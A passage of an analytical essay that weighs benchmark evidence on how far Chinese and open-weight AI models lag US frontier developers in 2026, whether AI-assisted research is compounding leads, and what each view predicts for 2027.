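| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models | 93 days |
| 8 December 2026 | 虎嗅网 | China and US, new index | 18 points |

### Why the measures disagree

Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more than closed developers do. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much this might matter. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The tests differ in other ways too, so tuning may not fully explain the larger gap on PortBench. Zhipu AI had placed its own model's coding ability between Claude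 Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which implied a lag of two months at most, since Opus 4.7 came out in April.

Followers also look closer to leaders on old tests than on new ones. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that using one set for all eras is a mistake. The formula behind the ECI shows why. Suppose two models are 8 ECI points apart and take a test whose difficulty equals the weaker model's capability, with a slope of 0.2, close to that of ARC-AGI. The weaker model should score 50% and the stronger one 83%. If both then improve by 10 ECI points, they should score 88% and 97%. The gap between their scores falls from 33 percentage points to 9, although they are still 8 ECI points apart.

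At the industry's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, those 10 points take about nine months. Bloomberg's gap fell from 15% to 3% over a similar period, so part of that fall could be an ageing test. (It would be a smaller part if LiveBench's questions got harder in the meantime.)

A new version of an index has the opposite effect, because testers remove questions that no longer separate the best models. Artificial Analysis now uses 40 of the 70 physics problems in the CritPt test, leaving out 30 that seven leading models solved on every attempt. On the remaining 40, GPT-6 Astra scores 72% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 45%. If both can solve the other 30, they would score 84% and 69% on the full set, a gap of 15 points instead of 27. The harder set is better for ranking today's models, but it can't show whether followers have fallen behind since January.

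The index also changed several times before October. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* lists versions 4.2 and 4.3 three days apart in September. The 4-point gap in January and the 3-point gap in October therefore come from slightly different tests, so even the apparent stability between them is uncertain.

Arena instead asks people to choose between two anonymous answers. In IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), which covers the third week of November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 1527 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, is 22nd with 1488. Under the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer Gemini's answer to Kimi's about 56% of the time. But these votes seem to miss much of what leading models have learned to do, since Claude Fable 5.2 has the same score, 1503, as Claude Opus 4.6 from nine months earlier. A close result on Arena is therefore weak evidence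 that a follower could automate research as well as the leader.

The lag can vary by several months depending on when it is measured, even when everyone agrees about capability. AISI compares release dates, and by that measure GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow cyber tasks when it came out. If no better open-weight model had appeared by mid-October, the lag would have grown to eight months. Epoch AI's average covers every day of its study period, including the waits between releases, so it should usually be longer than a lag measured on release day.

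Release dates also leave out models that companies have but don't sell. Suppose a Chinese model matched Claude Mythos Preview in December. It would be six months behind the restricted public version, Fable 5, but eight months behind the model that Anthropic's researchers had been using. The second figure matters more for AI-assisted research. Public data don't necessarily understate the lag, since followers may also have unreleased models, but leaders have more reason to hold a model back.

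A model's score also depends on how much computing power it can use on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the new Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, which costs ten times as much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, well above Claude's lowest score and well below its highest. Chinese models used to make up for lower scores by being cheaper, but 虎嗅网 reports that GLM-5.4 scores 42 at $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at $1.01. For a company running thousands of automated researchers on a fixed budget, that difference in cost may matter more than the difference between the flagship models.

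The private tests are probably the best guide to research ability, since research problems don't come with published answers. That favours lag estimates of six to ten months over estimates of three or four. But private tests also have the fewest results over time, so they show the size of the lag better than whether it is growing or shrinking.

### First place in 2026

OpenAI and Google are best treated as level on Epoch AI's scores early this year. OpenAI was first in January with GPT-5.2 Pro, Google took the lead on 19 February with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI took it back two weeks later with GPT-5.4 Pro, but the margins were about one point, far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was about three points ahead of Anthropic's best public model, though Anthropic had by then finished Mythos Preview.

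By July, Anthropic held the top places in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price*. It was first again in October, when version 5 of the index came out, and in December. The leading company changed at least three times in 2026, and these snapshots probably miss some changes. On Arena, however, Google was first in late November and Anthropic's newest model was seventh.

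A company that is widening its lead should gain more points than its rivals. The table compares the best scores on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index.

| Developer | 27 October | Early December | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 58 | 65 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 57 | 62 | 5 |
| Google | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Moonshot | 46 | 47 | 1 |
| Zhipu AI | 32 | 42 | 10 |

Anthropic's margin over the second-best company grew from 1 point to 3, but the spread among the three American leaders shrank from 8 points to 3. Google gained the most, and Zhipu gained more than Anthropic. Moonshot's one-point gain came from a higher score for the same model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which rose from 46 to 47.

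Gains over six weeks depend mostly on which companies happened to release a model. But the table doesn't support the idea that Anthropic or OpenAI is already pulling away from Google. It is also hard to name one overall leader, because five companies each had the top model on at least one of the nine tests in the October index, including Moonshot on a test of work in a computer terminal.

### Whether AI assistance has left a trace

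If progress in all leading models had sped up since October 2025 as much as METR estimates Anthropic's did, and followers' progress had not sped up, the lag would have grown from Epoch AI's figure of three months to almost nine. Epoch AI's figure for cyber skills in October 2026 is lower than that, and Raschka's figure for December is about three months. The lags on private tests are closer to nine months, but the comparison of 17 benchmarks had already found those lags about half a year after the acceleration began.

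This counts against the most extreme version of the compounding view, in which followers get no speed-up. It is weak evidence for or against milder versions, because the industry seems to have accelerated much less than Anthropic. With the 17% increase that METR's time horizons suggest, a follower that didn't speed up would lose only 1.7 months in a year. Epoch AI's two rules for deciding when a follower has caught up give lags that differ by more than that, so the loss could easily fail to show up in the available measurements.

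It is also unclear whether the gap is widening or narrowing. On the 17 benchmarks, the lag had been growing since January 2025, nine months before Anthropic's acceleration, so AI assistance is unlikely to have started the growth. R1 may have caught up unusually quickly, making the lag unusually short at the start of that period. CAISI's lag and Bloomberg's gap both shrank in 2026, while leading developers were giving more work to AI.

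The timing of the widening since late October fits the compounding view better. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI's researchers each got 5.7 working days of agent work per day in October, up from 0.5 in May. At Anthropic, the share of model development tasks done mainly by Claude under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Models released in November are probably the first built with close to that much help. But OpenAI's experiments per active experimenter were only 1.68 times their 2025 level, so the extra agent work had not produced a similar increase in experiments.

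祁 thinks two trends may be reinforcing each other: American companies are letting less of their models' ability reach competitors, and they are using more of it in their own research. But he says there isn't yet enough evidence of a lasting difference in research speed, which seems right. The new test version gives 55% of its weight to four complex agent tasks, where Chinese models have been weak. All three American leaders released new models in November, while Moonshot has not replaced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic had also tightened its defences against distillation, and 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have over 36 times DeepSeek's computing power by the end of the year. Any of these could account for a 6-point change. The American rule on overseas data centres probably didn't cause it, because the rule took effect only two weeks before the latest Chinese models came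 out.

The gap in scores can also widen without the lag getting longer. If followers go through the same acceleration a few months later, they will reach November's American models on the usual schedule, however far ahead those models score today. Today's lag can't show whether this will happen, because it measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. How long followers need to reach the November models will become clear only in 2027.

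### What each view predicts for 2027

Fable 5.2's score of 65 on version 5 is a convenient reference point because the date is known and no Chinese model is close to it.

| What to watch | AI assistance makes leads compound | Followers keep pace | Computing power and money decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lag on private tests | Longer with each generation of models | Steady in months, even if the gap in points grows | Longer while chips are scarce, shorter when supply improves |
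| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | One pulls away from rivals with as many chips | First place keeps changing hands | The order comes to match their computing power |
| First Chinese model to score 65 | After July 2027, with longer waits for later marks | Between March and July 2027 | October 2027 or later, unless China gets many more chips |

The dates for followers that keep pace assume a lag of four to eight months from November 2026. The last column uses the earlier 11-month estimate for a follower with a tenth of the leader's chips. The 20-month estimate, which counts only computing power, would give July 2028. The compounding view doesn't imply an exact date, so the stronger test is whether each new mark takes followers longer to reach than the one before.

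A late Chinese model would fit both the compounding view and the view that computing power determines who leads. If leaders had stopped most of the leaks by then, it wouldn't refute the view that followers keep pace either. The American companies provide a cleaner comparison. Google's recent gain fits the computing power view, since Google probably had more chips than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but it also fits ordinary turnover. If Google is still level with Anthropic at the end of 2027, after another year in which both use AI heavily for research, it will be hard to argue that Anthropic's early acceleration gave it a compounding lead.

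These measurements require a scale that stays the same for a year. In October, Artificial Analysis launched a second index, the Progress Index, to track capability over time on one continuous scale. It may be more useful here than the better-known index, which had at least three new versions between September and the end of October.
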